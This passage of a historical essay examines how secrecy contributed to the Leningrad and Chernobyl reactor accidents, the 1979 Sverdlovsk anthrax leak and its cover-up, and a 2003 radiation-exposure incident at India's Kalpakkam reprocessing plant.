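The first RBMK power station stood on the coast near Leningrad. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the events there in the early hours of 30 November 1975, mostly from memoirs. The night shift was taking one of Unit 1's two turbines out of service for repair. An operator disconnected the wrong one, the reactor shut down automatically, and xenon began to build up. Waiting for it to decay would have meant losing a day or two of electricity generation. The deputy shift head ordered an immediate restart, which required the crew to break the rules by withdrawing almost every control rod.

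Mikhail Karrask, the engineer at the controls, could restart only one part of the core. That part overheated, a channel burst, and the accident damaged nearly 100 fuel assemblies. Estimates of the release range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, or about 5 to 55 PBq, compared with the 74 PBq that drifted away from Mayak in 1957. The effects on people and land were apparently slight, but nobody told the neighbours. Vitaly Abakumov, who was on shift that night, later argued that Karrask's skill had caused the accident, because other engineers could not have restarted the reactor in that condition.

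The Leningrad station belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the weapons ministry that also ran Mayak, while Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Power. The weapons ministry investigated the Leningrad accident itself. According to Yusov and colleagues, it did not let the Ministry of Power's specialists take part or read the findings, although they were preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the control room the day after the accident and asked to see the shift log. The station's director had forbidden staff to share this information with anyone from the other ministry.

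The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the burst channel. Shteynberg's commission was not convinced, because the specialists the weapons ministry assembled in 1976 had recommended changes to the reactor. They wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, which the RBMK got only after Chernobyl. The designers did add automatic controls for individual parts of the core, set the 15-rod minimum, and switch to slightly richer fuel to make the core more stable. INSAG called these changes very limited.

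Chernobyl's operators received the 15-rod rule without the history behind it. INSAG-7 blames poor communication between the operating organisations for leaving them "not aware of the nature and causes" of the Leningrad accident. They may have heard of it, and Borets certainly had. But someone who knew how the Leningrad crew had wrecked their core would have had a reason to take the rule seriously on the night of the Chernobyl accident.

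Knowing the full story of the Leningrad accident might still not have been enough to prevent Chernobyl. The accident showed that an RBMK full of xenon, with almost no control rods in it, was dangerous to run. It did not show that the shutdown button was dangerous, because Karrask had stopped his reactor by pressing the same button. The government also did not wait for lessons from the accident. The Council of Ministers approved the design of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors the next day, 1 December 1975.

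### The burst channel of 1982 and the rods in 1983

Chernobyl had its own accident on 9 September 1982, during the startup of Unit 1 after an overhaul. At 20 per cent power, one of the channels split and water got into the graphite. Vakulenko (1982), head of the Kiev branch of the KGB, the Soviet security service, informed Moscow the next day in *Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop of Chernobyl*. He wrote that the operators had shut the reactor down, that replacing the channel would take about five days, and that there was no high contamination inside the plant. The report was secret, but Chernobyl's own staff almost certainly knew about the accident, so if they failed to learn from it, secrecy was not the main reason. INSAG counted it, along with the Leningrad accident, as one that had exposed major weaknesses in the RBMK but led to very little change.

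Engineers found the fault in the rods at the end of 1983, while testing two new reactors, the first unit at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4, before putting them into service.

On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the RBMK reactor, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction. It expected closer analysis to reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor wrote to all RBMK stations that it planned to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and require them to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core.

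The limit never came into force. Engineers had proposed lengthening the graphite and the absorbing part of the rods, but the designers did neither. Most stations, including Chernobyl, had not carried out a 1977 proposal to push short rods up into the bottom of the core during an emergency shutdown. The IAEA report describes a widespread view that the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never arise. Those conditions arose in almost every detail 28 months after the discovery.

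The stations had received the information, but nobody followed it up. It does not seem to have reached the control rooms, where operators worked from unchanged instructions.

The commission thought the proposals of 1983 and 1984 might have prevented the accident if carried out. The 150-rod limit would not have been enough on its own, because it allowed operators to run the reactor with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

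### What the KGB reported

The archive that published Vakulenko's report presents it as proof that the Soviet government knew about Chernobyl's deficiencies, and the government did know about some of them. In *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant*, the KGB (1979) described foundation pillars up to 150 millimetres out of line and damaged waterproofing that workers had buried on a deputy director's orders. Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, sent the KGB's report to the Communist Party's Central Committee, which filed it away. Andropov later led the country, from late 1982 until early 1984.

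In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, Samoilov (1983) called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous stations in the country. The first two units at each had no emergency system for flooding the core, and adding a protective shell to an RBMK was practically impossible.

In July 1984 an informant at a nuclear research institute told another KGB officer that the joints between the zirconium and steel parts of the channels had failed repeatedly at Chernobyl and Kursk (Nikifiorov, 1984, *Information about an Interview with Trusted Individual "Zh. V.A."*). Leningrad had better joints, but the factory could not make enough of them to keep up with the schedule for new reactors. The informant still wanted the country to keep building RBMKs, because it could not produce enough of the alternative.

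A month later a KGB colonel asked colleagues in Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl station, to have specialists examine Units 1 and 2 and the causes of earlier accidents. Turko (1984), in *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*, complained that the station had kept running after such ruptures because the European part of the country depended on its electricity.

These were sensible warnings about real hazards, but none of the KGB's reports mentions steam or rods that could raise the power, and Samoilov and Nikifiorov described hazards at Chernobyl only in Units 1 and 2. Correcting every defect on these lists would still have left Unit 4 with the same rods on the night of the test. Turko's request could have revealed more, since a thorough study of earlier accidents might have turned up the Kurchatov Institute's letter. All these reports were secret, so the engineers best able to judge them could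 not read them.

### Secrecy, separate ministries and complacency

The refusal to share the Leningrad findings is the best evidence that secrecy contributed to the accident. Even in this case, rivalry between ministries may have mattered as much as military secrecy. Borets was already training inside the station to operate the same reactor, but the director kept the log from him because he worked for a different ministry.

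Classification does much less to explain the failure to fix the control rods. The designers, the Kurchatov Institute and the managers of the RBMK stations all knew about the problem and could have acted on it without revealing anything to outsiders. They did not, apparently because changes were expensive or inconvenient and they did not expect an accident.

An effective regulator could have forced the designers to act. Shteynberg's commission compared Unit 4 with the Soviet Union's own 1974 reactor safety rules and found that it violated nine articles. One of these required the designers to list every departure from the rules and get permission for it. They listed none, and the regulators approved the safety report in 1975. At the time, the main nuclear regulator was a division of the weapons ministry whose institute had designed the reactor. A regulator in that position could have failed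 even without secrecy, but outside physicists could have checked the safety report if the government had published it.

Some of the ignorance had causes other than secrecy. Soviet computers were poor, and programs that could model such a large core in three dimensions became available only shortly before the accident. Complacency also played a part, and the weapons program encouraged it in a way that had little to do with withholding information. Representatives of the Kurchatov Institute later explained that years of running military reactors without accidents had convinced the designers that correct written instructions were enough to guarantee safety. People outside the weapons program had no way to check that record.

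Secrecy was at most a partial cause of the Chernobyl accident. It was probably the main reason the operators did not understand what had gone wrong at Leningrad, but only a minor reason nobody had replaced the faulty control rods. Better information about Leningrad might have kept the operators from getting the reactor into a dangerous state. Once it was in that state, the rods probably turned a reckless test into an explosion, and the people who could have replaced them knew about the fault.

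### Who took the blame

At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986, the Soviet delegation described the steam effect but kept the rod fault from INSAG. Its report, by Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues, including the chemist Valery Legasov, blamed the accident on an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff.

Soviet experts had identified faults in the reactor's design months before the Vienna report. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the rods and the steam effect rather than the operators. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. At the end of May a group of experts from the Ministry of Power, including Abagyan, also listed the design of the rods among the causes. In June Aleksandrov, who had been scientific director of the first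 RBMK station, chaired two meetings that reduced the causes to staff errors, and the Vienna report adopted that conclusion.

The omission was soon discovered. Western analysts who put the Soviet data into their own models struggled to reproduce the surge, so they suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts admitted the effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987. INSAG issued its own correction five years later.

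The authorities announced changes at other RBMK stations less than six weeks after the accident, before the truth about its causes came out. Nearly all the rods had to be kept at least 1.2 metres inside the core, and the minimum was raised from 15 rods to 30. Shteynberg's commission pointed out that these measures hardly fitted the official story, which blamed only the staff.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, went to prison. He maintained for the rest of his life that the reactor's design had caused the explosion, and told INSAG that the power had fallen so low that night because the control system was not working properly. Much of the later evidence supports him. Soviet experts had told INSAG that safety rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. No rule forbade running all eight pumps either. The chief engineer had authorised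 disconnecting the emergency cooling, and the operators were following procedure when they blocked one of the automatic shutdown signals.

Shteynberg's commission also found that the reactor could have reached the same condition without anyone breaking a rule. If an automatic system had cut the power when the core held the permitted 26 rods, xenon could have brought that number below 15 within about an hour. Shutting the reactor down after that might have destroyed it. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl, which may have made him sympathetic to the staff, but INSAG accepted many of his commission's corrections.

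INSAG still faulted the operators. They had broken the rule on the minimum number of control rods for hours on 25 April, and again that night. When they could not reach 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think, which INSAG considered their most reprehensible act. It also pointed out that, because of where they had positioned the rods, an emergency shutdown would have worked badly even without the graphite fault.

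Both the reactor's designers and its operators seem to have been at fault. Psychologists who compared Chernobyl's staff with those at other Soviet stations found them no better or worse. The Leningrad crew had taken much the same risk in 1975 and received only reprimands. Designers should expect operators to bend rules under pressure to produce electricity, and should not build a reactor that can explode when they do. But Dyatlov's team had nearly an hour after the power collapsed to call off the test, and could have seen that the reactor was no longer in the state the plan required without knowing about the control rods' graphite tips.

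### What the leaders and the public heard

The first reports to Moscow were false. According to documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reported that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The energy ministry told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that staff were cooling the core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate Pripyat. It is unclear whether Bryukhanov lied or could not believe what had happened. Within days, the Politburo heard that the reactor was practically destroyed.

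Vladimir Gubarev, science editor of the party newspaper *Pravda*, wrote to the Central Committee that the radiation situation in Pripyat had been clear within an hour. There was no evacuation plan, and local officials would do nothing without orders from Moscow. He blamed secrecy and incompetence for unnecessary deaths, especially among firefighters. Buses began evacuating Pripyat's nearly 50,000 residents on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion. The government first announced the accident publicly on the evening of 28 April, after instruments in Sweden had detected the fallout.

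According to the document collection *Chornobylske dosye KGB*, the KGB's first tasks were to look for sabotage and to stop information about the accident from leaking. A notice in the archive collection *Chernobyl nuclear accident* records that by 8 May its officers were also working to keep information from foreign journalists. This secrecy led outsiders to stop believing even accurate statements, as Shlyakhter and Wilson would have expected. American intelligence agencies called the official figure of two deaths preposterous, although it was correct for the first day.

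On 8 May the Soviet health ministry raised the permitted radiation exposure for the public tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament who copied the Politburo's secret Chernobyl records in 1991, believes this explains why hospitals suddenly began discharging patients. Her own figures support this only weakly. The number of people in hospital rose from 3,454 on 6 May to 10,198 on 12 May, four days after the change. Only 345 of the 10,198 had symptoms of radiation sickness, so doctors may have had good reason to send most of the others home. Governments often accept higher limits in an emergency, but keeping the decision secret from the people it affected is harder to defend.

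Other secret decisions are even harder to defend. In June the Politburo's Chernobyl group allowed children and pregnant women to return to places where they might receive up to 10 rem (0.1 sieverts) in the first year, two-thirds of the dose Mayak had allowed its workers in 1957. The group's records from August include advice to mix contaminated meat with ten times as much clean meat for sausages and tins, and to distribute it as widely as possible across the country. This kept each person's dose low but gave nobody the chance to refuse the meat.

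### Iodine, milk and thyroid cancer

The worst health effect of the delay came from radioactive iodine. Cows ate contaminated grass, children drank the milk, and the iodine collected in their thyroid glands. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so most of the dose comes in the first few weeks. Tablets of ordinary iodine fill the thyroid and keep the radioactive kind out, but they work well only if people take them before exposure or within hours of it.

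Polish scientists detected the fallout on 28 April with their own instruments, and the government began distributing iodine the next day. Health workers gave it to about 10.5 million children and 7 million adults, and the authorities restricted fresh milk for young children. In the Soviet Union, many people in Pripyat received iodine tablets soon after the accident, but most villagers in the contaminated areas got them late or not at all. Many families also kept drinking milk from their own cows.

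Poland was farther away and received less radioactive iodine, so its children would have had lower doses even without the tablets. The comparison therefore cannot establish how many cancers the tablets prevented. But Poland's response shows that a government could organise a mass distribution within days, even without advance warning from Moscow.

A Soviet prosecutor later gave Yaroshinskaya dose figures for the area with the most iodine-131, where 160,000 children under seven had lived. According to the National Security Archive documents, 17 per cent of the children received more than 100 rem to the thyroid, compared with 2 per cent of adults. Children's doses were higher because their thyroids are small and they drink a lot of milk.

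Yaroshinskaya wrongly adds that a dose of 100 rem guarantees cancer. If it did, about 27,000 children (17 per cent of 160,000) would get cancer. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) counted fewer than 20,000 thyroid cancers from all causes between 1991 and 2015 in a far larger group, which included everyone in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most contaminated regions of Russia who had been under 18 at the time of the accident.

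In 2018, UNSCEAR estimated that radiation had caused about a quarter of the thyroid cancer cases among those who were not evacuated, with a range from 7 to 50 per cent. If the same share applies to the whole group, the accident had caused roughly 5,000 thyroid cancers by 2015, though the number could be anywhere from less than 1,500 to nearly 10,000. Most of the other cases were recorded because thyroid cancer becomes more common as people grow up and doctors were looking for it much more carefully. Few patients die of it. Of the nearly 7,000 cases UNSCEAR had counted by 2005, 15 had been fatal.

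UNSCEAR blamed the high doses on contaminated milk and the lack of prompt countermeasures. Switching children to powdered milk for a few weeks would have prevented much of the exposure. Poor planning and shortages in the villages would have made this difficult even without secrecy. But many parents had a cow and no reason to think its milk was unsafe, and a radio announcement in the first days could have warned them.

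## Sverdlovsk and the concealment of a forbidden program

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from an army weapons plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat, and no leader publicly admitted the accident for 13 years, by which time the Soviet Union no longer existed. By comparison, the Soviet government took less than three days to admit that there had been an accident at Chernobyl.

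Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. Its bacterium forms dormant spores that can survive for decades. People catch the disease through a cut in the skin, by eating meat from an infected animal, or by breathing in spores. The skin form rarely kills patients who get antibiotics, but the inhaled form kills most people who do not get them early. Livestock around Sverdlovsk had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, so the story about infected meat was believable.

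The army had a reason to lie that Mayak's managers lacked. The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its own program just as it signed. Anyone who admitted that anthrax had escaped from an army site would soon have had to explain what the army was doing with it.

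The secrecy was older than the treaty. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the program to a secret decree of 1928, and officials would probably have tried to hide the accident without any treaty, as they had at Mayak. The treaty mainly made it more damaging to tell the truth later. But because it permits defensive research, officials could have admitted that anthrax had escaped and said that it came from work on a vaccine. In the early 1990s, officials at the site did say that they had been developing a vaccine in 1979, though they still denied knowing of any escape.

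### Reconstructing the outbreak

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, got permission to take a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and again in 1993. Local medical officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak without those records.

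The Russian government had a list of 68 dead, compiled from KGB records, which it used to compensate the families. The team matched 61 grave markers in the victims' section of the cemetery to names on this list. Pathologists who had worked through the epidemic still had notes on 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, mainly to find out where each person had been before falling ill.

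From this evidence, the team compiled a table of 77 patients, of whom 66 died and 11 survived. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77, and mapped where each of these people would have been on a working day. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the army's microbiology site, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip.

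Five army reservists made it possible to date the release. They lived and worked elsewhere but attended classes in the first week of April at Compound 32, the base next to Compound 19. One family had a diary showing that the classes began on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it seldom did so again that month. Livestock died in six villages on the same line. The farthest was 50 kilometres away, and the first sheep died there on 5 April.

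This evidence is strong because it comes from separate sources. The KGB could have altered the list of the dead, but not the airport's weather data, which the team got from an archive in Colorado. But the team did no interviews inside Compound 19, where five of the dead had lived, and could not explain why nobody under 24 caught the inhaled form of anthrax.

Some people in Russia rejected the conclusion. Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve (2001), in *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, blamed saboteurs who they thought had sprayed spores in the streets at night. They objected that inhaled anthrax should cause illness within six days, while this outbreak went on for weeks, and that the wind almost never blew from the compound towards the victims that April. But because that wind was so rare, the outbreak can be tied to a single day. Spores that stayed alive in the lungs could explain the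 later cases, since experiments on monkeys had shown by the 1950s that they can survive there for weeks before causing illness.

They also claimed that the bacteria came from South Africa and North America. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered almost the whole genome from the preserved tissue of two victims. The strain's closest relatives were two Asian vaccine strains, one of them Russian. The researchers found no mixture of strains, genetic engineering or antibiotic resistance. Two specimens are too few to establish what infected the other victims, and an earlier DNA study had reported several strains among the victims.

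### How the spores got out

No foreign investigator has ever entered the plant, and every published account of the cause is second-hand. The best known comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the outwardly civilian branch of the Soviet program. He left for the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard*, Alibek and Handelman (1999) write that a technician removed a clogged exhaust filter at the end of a shift and left his supervisor a note, but the supervisor did not record the removal in the logbook. The manager of the next shift checked the logbook, found nothing unusual and started the machines. A worker noticed the missing filter several hours later.

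Alibek was not there, and some of what his colleagues told him is wrong. He dates the accident to Friday 30 March and suspects the KGB of forging the later dates, but the five reservists had not yet started their classes that day. He also writes that nearly all the night shift at a nearby ceramics factory died. Meselson's team found 18 patients from that factory, which had about 1,500 daytime employees.

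In Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, Paul Keim, David Walker and Raymond Zilinskas (2017) describe a wider failure of the air-handling system. Zilinskas had earlier co-written a long history of the Soviet program with Milton Leitenberg, based partly on interviews with former staff. According to the article, the day crew removed two filters on 2 April to check them. They later claimed to have warned the operations centre not to use that machine, but the night crew never got the message. With some filters missing, another one clogged and burst. The night crew noticed at once but needed three hours to shut everything down.

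In both accounts, filters were missing and one shift did not know what the previous one had done. The accounts are not fully independent, since both rest on what people around the program told each other. Both also place the release on a night shift, but the reservists went home every evening, which is one reason to think it happened in the daytime. A missing filter is therefore probable, but the rest of either story is uncertain.

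Secrecy does little to explain the missing filter, since a message between shifts can get lost in any factory and germs have also escaped from laboratories that were not secret. It better explains why so many people lived and worked next to the plant. When the army set up its laboratory in 1949, the site was well outside the city. Fifteen years later the city had grown around it, but the Ministry of Defence chose to expand the plant there anyway, and the neighbours could not object because they did not know about the hazard.

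Soviet leaders already knew that such a facility should not be near a city. Zilinskas writes that in 1937 a researcher at a biological warfare institute near Moscow unknowingly caught plague in an experiment and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away.

### How much escaped

Meselson and his colleagues estimated from the number of deaths that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The range is wide because nobody knows how many spores it takes to kill a person, and experiments on monkeys produced very different estimates. *Physiological Responses to a Single Low-Dose of Bacillus anthracis Spores*, a 2020 study of rabbits, notes that there is still no technical consensus on how the dose relates to the risk in humans.

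American intelligence analysts thought that pounds must have been released. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) quotes William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, who recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his figure. Keim et al. mention a third estimate, of up to a kilogram of contaminated material containing no more than about a gram of spores, which might make both sides partly right.

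The quantity of spores mattered under the treaty because a gram could have come from permitted research, while pounds would have meant production. The 1994 investigation therefore proved that the anthrax came from an army site, but not that the army had broken the treaty. The evidence of a violation comes from people who had worked in the program and from the Russian president.

Even the larger estimates do not support Alibek's claim, in an interview for Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*, that a wind towards the city could have killed hundreds of thousands. With a different wind, several times as many people might have died, but thousands of times as many is unlikely. The neighbourhood beside the compounds was already crowded, with about 10,000 people per square kilometre, and in the factory building with the most cases only about 2 per cent of the workers fell ill.

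### What a warning could have done

Staff at the plant knew within hours that spores had escaped. According to Scientific American, the commander of Compound 19 reported this to the Ministry of Defence in Moscow, which told him to keep quiet. But Alibek heard that nobody had told the ministry. In both accounts, nobody told the city's doctors.

Doctors had to rely on autopsies to identify the disease. Roza Gazieva, who ran admissions at one of the hospitals, remembered a night when so many patients came in that staff laid them in the corridors, and four died. Some who felt better after first aid left for home and were later found unconscious outside. The Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка*, an investigation of Russia's chemical and biological weapons program, includes her account and reports that doctors had attributed some of the first deaths to pneumonia. Autopsies then pointed to anthrax,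 and laboratory tests confirmed it on 11 April, nine days after the release. At least 21 people had died by the end of that day.

A warning on the night of 2 April could have saved most of the victims. Antibiotics usually prevent inhaled anthrax if taken before symptoms appear, but they seldom save people already gravely ill. Meselson and his colleagues list the first day of symptoms for 50 of the 66 dead. Of those 50, only two had fallen ill by 5 April, three days after the release, 11 by 8 April, and 23 by the day of the laboratory confirmation. The genome study found no sign of antibiotic resistance in the strain, and the city had tetracycline, which medical teams later gave to patients' households.

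Two models suggest how much difference early treatment makes. Dean Wilkening, a physicist at Stanford University's centre for international security, used data from Sverdlovsk to predict the results of an attack on Washington. He calculated that antibiotics within three days would save 90 per cent of the people exposed. Johns Hopkins Public Health's *Quick Antibiotic Response Key to Containing Anthrax* describes an earlier model in which treatment begun within six days and continued for 60 days prevented about 70 per cent of cases. Applied crudely to Sverdlovsk, these figures mean that 45 to 60 of the 66 people who died might have lived.

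That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that nearly everyone in the path of the cloud would have received and taken the tablets. About 7,000 people lived in the most exposed neighbourhood, and the two compounds housed another 15,000. Health workers later vaccinated some 47,000 people, so they could have reached this many, but perhaps not in three days.

Nobody knows whether people would also have taken the tablets for long enough. One man fell fatally ill on 12 May, 40 days after the release, and an ordinary course of antibiotics would have ended well before then. A general who had been in Sverdlovsk told Alibek that officers expected the deaths to stop within days and could not understand why they went on for six weeks. Doctors who had been told only that spores had escaped might also have expected the deaths to stop within days. But the monkey experiments had been published in scientific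 journals, and a specialist who knew what to look for might have found them.

After 11 April the cover story did less harm because doctors knew which disease they were treating, but it still misled them about the source. Medical teams disinfected patients' kitchens and tested their meat. At checkpoints on the roads from the south, officials confiscated and burned uninspected meat, while posters and newspaper articles warned the public not to eat it. If doctors had known about the cloud, they could have started with the people who worked downwind.

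From mid-April, clinics in the worst-hit district offered a vaccine to healthy people aged 18 to 55, and about 80 per cent of the 59,000 eligible people had at least one injection. Alibek was told that thousands also received antibiotics. These measures may have saved lives, but the number cannot be known without records of who received what. Of the 18 people known to have fallen fatally ill from 15 April on, 17 were in the age range for the vaccine.

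Some of the people in charge probably knew the truth by then. Alibek writes that the general who commanded the army's biological weapons program and Deputy Health Minister Pyotr Burgasov flew in about a week after the accident. The choice of district for the vaccinations is consistent with this, although most of the known patients lived there anyway.

Alibek also blames the clean-up, in which fire brigades hosed down buildings and trees. He believes this stirred up the spores and turned a medical emergency into a small epidemic. Meselson's team thought few if any people had inhaled spores stirred up this way. The number of new fatal cases fell steadily from week to week, as expected after a single exposure.

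### How outsiders came to believe the meat story

The first news reached the West in October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident. Early in 1980 the paper reported an explosion at a secret base near Sverdlovsk, with about a thousand dead. American analysts reexamined satellite pictures from the spring of 1979 and found roadblocks and what looked like decontamination trucks around Compound 19. When the United States made its suspicions public in March 1980, the Soviet news agency Tass replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying".

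The Americans correctly identified the source but got much else wrong. Like the Soviet general, they thought inhaled anthrax kills within days. To explain why people kept dying for weeks, they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the cloud. In a memorandum from about 1980, the CIA also wrote that the Soviet authorities had used military forces almost exclusively to deal with the outbreak. Meselson's team later found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical response.

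The CIA had asked Meselson to look at the evidence, and he had doubts. The evidence showed no sign of the intestinal anthrax that the theory required, and most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American physics professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. The US government was also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that Meselson helped investigate and that turned out to be unsubstantiated.

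Letters in the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* show that Meselson was proposing a visit to the city by July 1983. Soviet officials instead invited him to Moscow in 1986 to meet four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. The researcher Chas Bartolome recounts that in September of that year the Soviet health ministry added to its story, tracing the infection to bone meal made from diseased cattle.

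In April 1988 two of the doctors came to the United States and described 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form. They reported 64 deaths, all in the intestinal group. They brought some autopsy data and pointed out that vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He also asked for a full on-site investigation.

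His mistake was understandable. Animals really had died of anthrax, and the reported number of human deaths was about right. But the Soviet side chose what to show him, and he could not check it against the victims' addresses and workplaces or examine the tissue himself. When he finally reached the city, local pathologists showed his team slides of tissue from between the victims' lungs, with the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Until then, the limited access had probably helped the Soviet government more than a flat refusal would have, because a respected opponent of biological weapons had vouched for its story.

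### What changed afterwards

After the accident, party leaders suspended production at Sverdlovsk, and the army lobbied to restart it. In 1981, according to Alibek, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a secret decree that moved the work to Stepnogorsk, a remote site in northern Kazakhstan, and gave it to Biopreparat. Alibek went there as deputy director and soon took over the plant.

The army seems to have lost anthrax production to Stepnogorsk mainly for the sake of secrecy. It could not go on making anthrax in Sverdlovsk with Western intelligence agencies watching, and Biopreparat's civilian front made the work easier to hide. The move may also have made the program safer for the public, because fewer people lived downwind of Stepnogorsk. The new plant was larger than the army's, with an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

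The army drew some criticism in private. In February 1981 Alibek showed two senior visitors round another laboratory. One of them, the new commander of the army's program, joked that his own installations got by with less protective glass. The other, who Alibek later heard was a high party official, replied that with more of it the army might have avoided Sverdlovsk. The only people Alibek mentions going to prison over the outbreak are several black-market traders charged with selling contaminated meat.

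The Soviet Union also escaped a formal penalty abroad. The United States accused it of violations for years but never filed the official complaint that the convention allows, and the convention has no inspectors who could have demanded entry to Compound 19.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, made the first admission as president of Russia. In February 1992 he told US President George Bush that the outbreak had resulted from an accident at a biological weapons site, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted the military was to blame. By his account, Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB at the time of the accident, had telephoned the defence minister and ordered him to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin had believed this was done, but later discovered that the work had moved elsewhere. He banned the program in 1992, but the Russian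 military hid what remained of it from the civilian leadership.

By 1995 Russian diplomats were again insisting that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever had biological weapons. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general at the defence ministry, told a newspaper that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although the government's compensation list included five residents of Compound 19. Russia has still not declassified the program's documents, and Compound 19 remains closed. Yeltsin had also promised pensions to the families of the dead, but according to Wampler and Blanton, they had apparently still not received the promised increase nine years later.

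## Whether secrecy was the cause

Mayak, Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk shared much more than secrecy. Their managers worked to deadlines they could not question, often with poor equipment, in a state where one party controlled the government and the press and victims had little hope of winning in court. Any of these conditions could make an accident more likely. Since all three places had all of them, comparing the three cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the rest. The conditions also tend to occur together, because a government powerful enough to make a plant skip a safety test can usually stop people from talking about it too.

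Like the disasters that Turner and Chernov studied, these cases are known because they ended badly. The Soviet Union had many closed sites, and outsiders know of no disaster at most of them. Three disasters at five sites would be a terrible record, but three at five hundred might be better than the record of the ordinary chemical industry. Nobody can work out the rate without a full list of the sites and their accidents.

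A fairer test would compare programs that differ in secrecy but little else. Nobody can run this as an experiment, but India came close when it removed the more secretive half of its nuclear industry from its regulator's oversight. The wartime American bomb project also came close when it told the staff of a secret plant about a hazard they hadn't known they were working with.

### India's weapons laboratory and its power stations

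The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Mumbai designs India's nuclear weapons and runs reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Until 2000 the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board oversaw both BARC and the country's nuclear power stations. That year, two years after India tested nuclear bombs, the government removed BARC from the board's authority and left it to supervise its own safety, while the power stations stayed under the board. BARC's program was classified, but its existence was never hidden. BARC and the power stations still belonged to the same Department of Atomic Energy, in a country with elections, trade unions and a free press.

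On 21 January 2003, workers at BARC's reprocessing plant at Kalpakkam, on the coast south of Chennai, went to collect a sample of low-level waste. According to *Safety First?* (Ramana and Kumar, 2010), a valve had failed and let in waste that was much more radioactive. The area had no radiation monitor and nothing to detect a failed valve, so nobody knew until someone processed the sample. By then, six workers had received high doses. India Together puts the doses at 280 to 420 millisieverts, 9 to 14 times India's annual limit.

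A safety committee recommended shutting the plant, but BARC's managers kept it running. The employees' union sent the director ten demands, including one for a full-time safety officer, and reminded him of two other incidents in the previous two years. He did not reply, and some months later the union went on strike. The managers transferred some of the organisers and threatened other workers, and the strike collapsed within two days. The union then leaked the story to the press. In Outlook's *An Accidental Incident*, BARC's director called the incident the worst case of radiation exposure in four decades and blamed overenthusiastic workers. The plant finally closed in July, according to siliconindia's *Kalpakkam nuclear plant reopens* (2003), and started up again in December.

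A power station that still had a regulator closed sooner than the plant at Kalpakkam. On 10 March 2004, the power of a reactor at Kakrapar rose out of control during refuelling. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the regulatory board ordered the reactor to shut down on 22 April, six weeks later, and criticised the plant's safety culture. At Kalpakkam, a shutdown took about six months, a strike and a leak to the press. Ramana and Kumar do not consider the board independent, but it could order a shutdown, while BARC's managers could ignore their safety committee.

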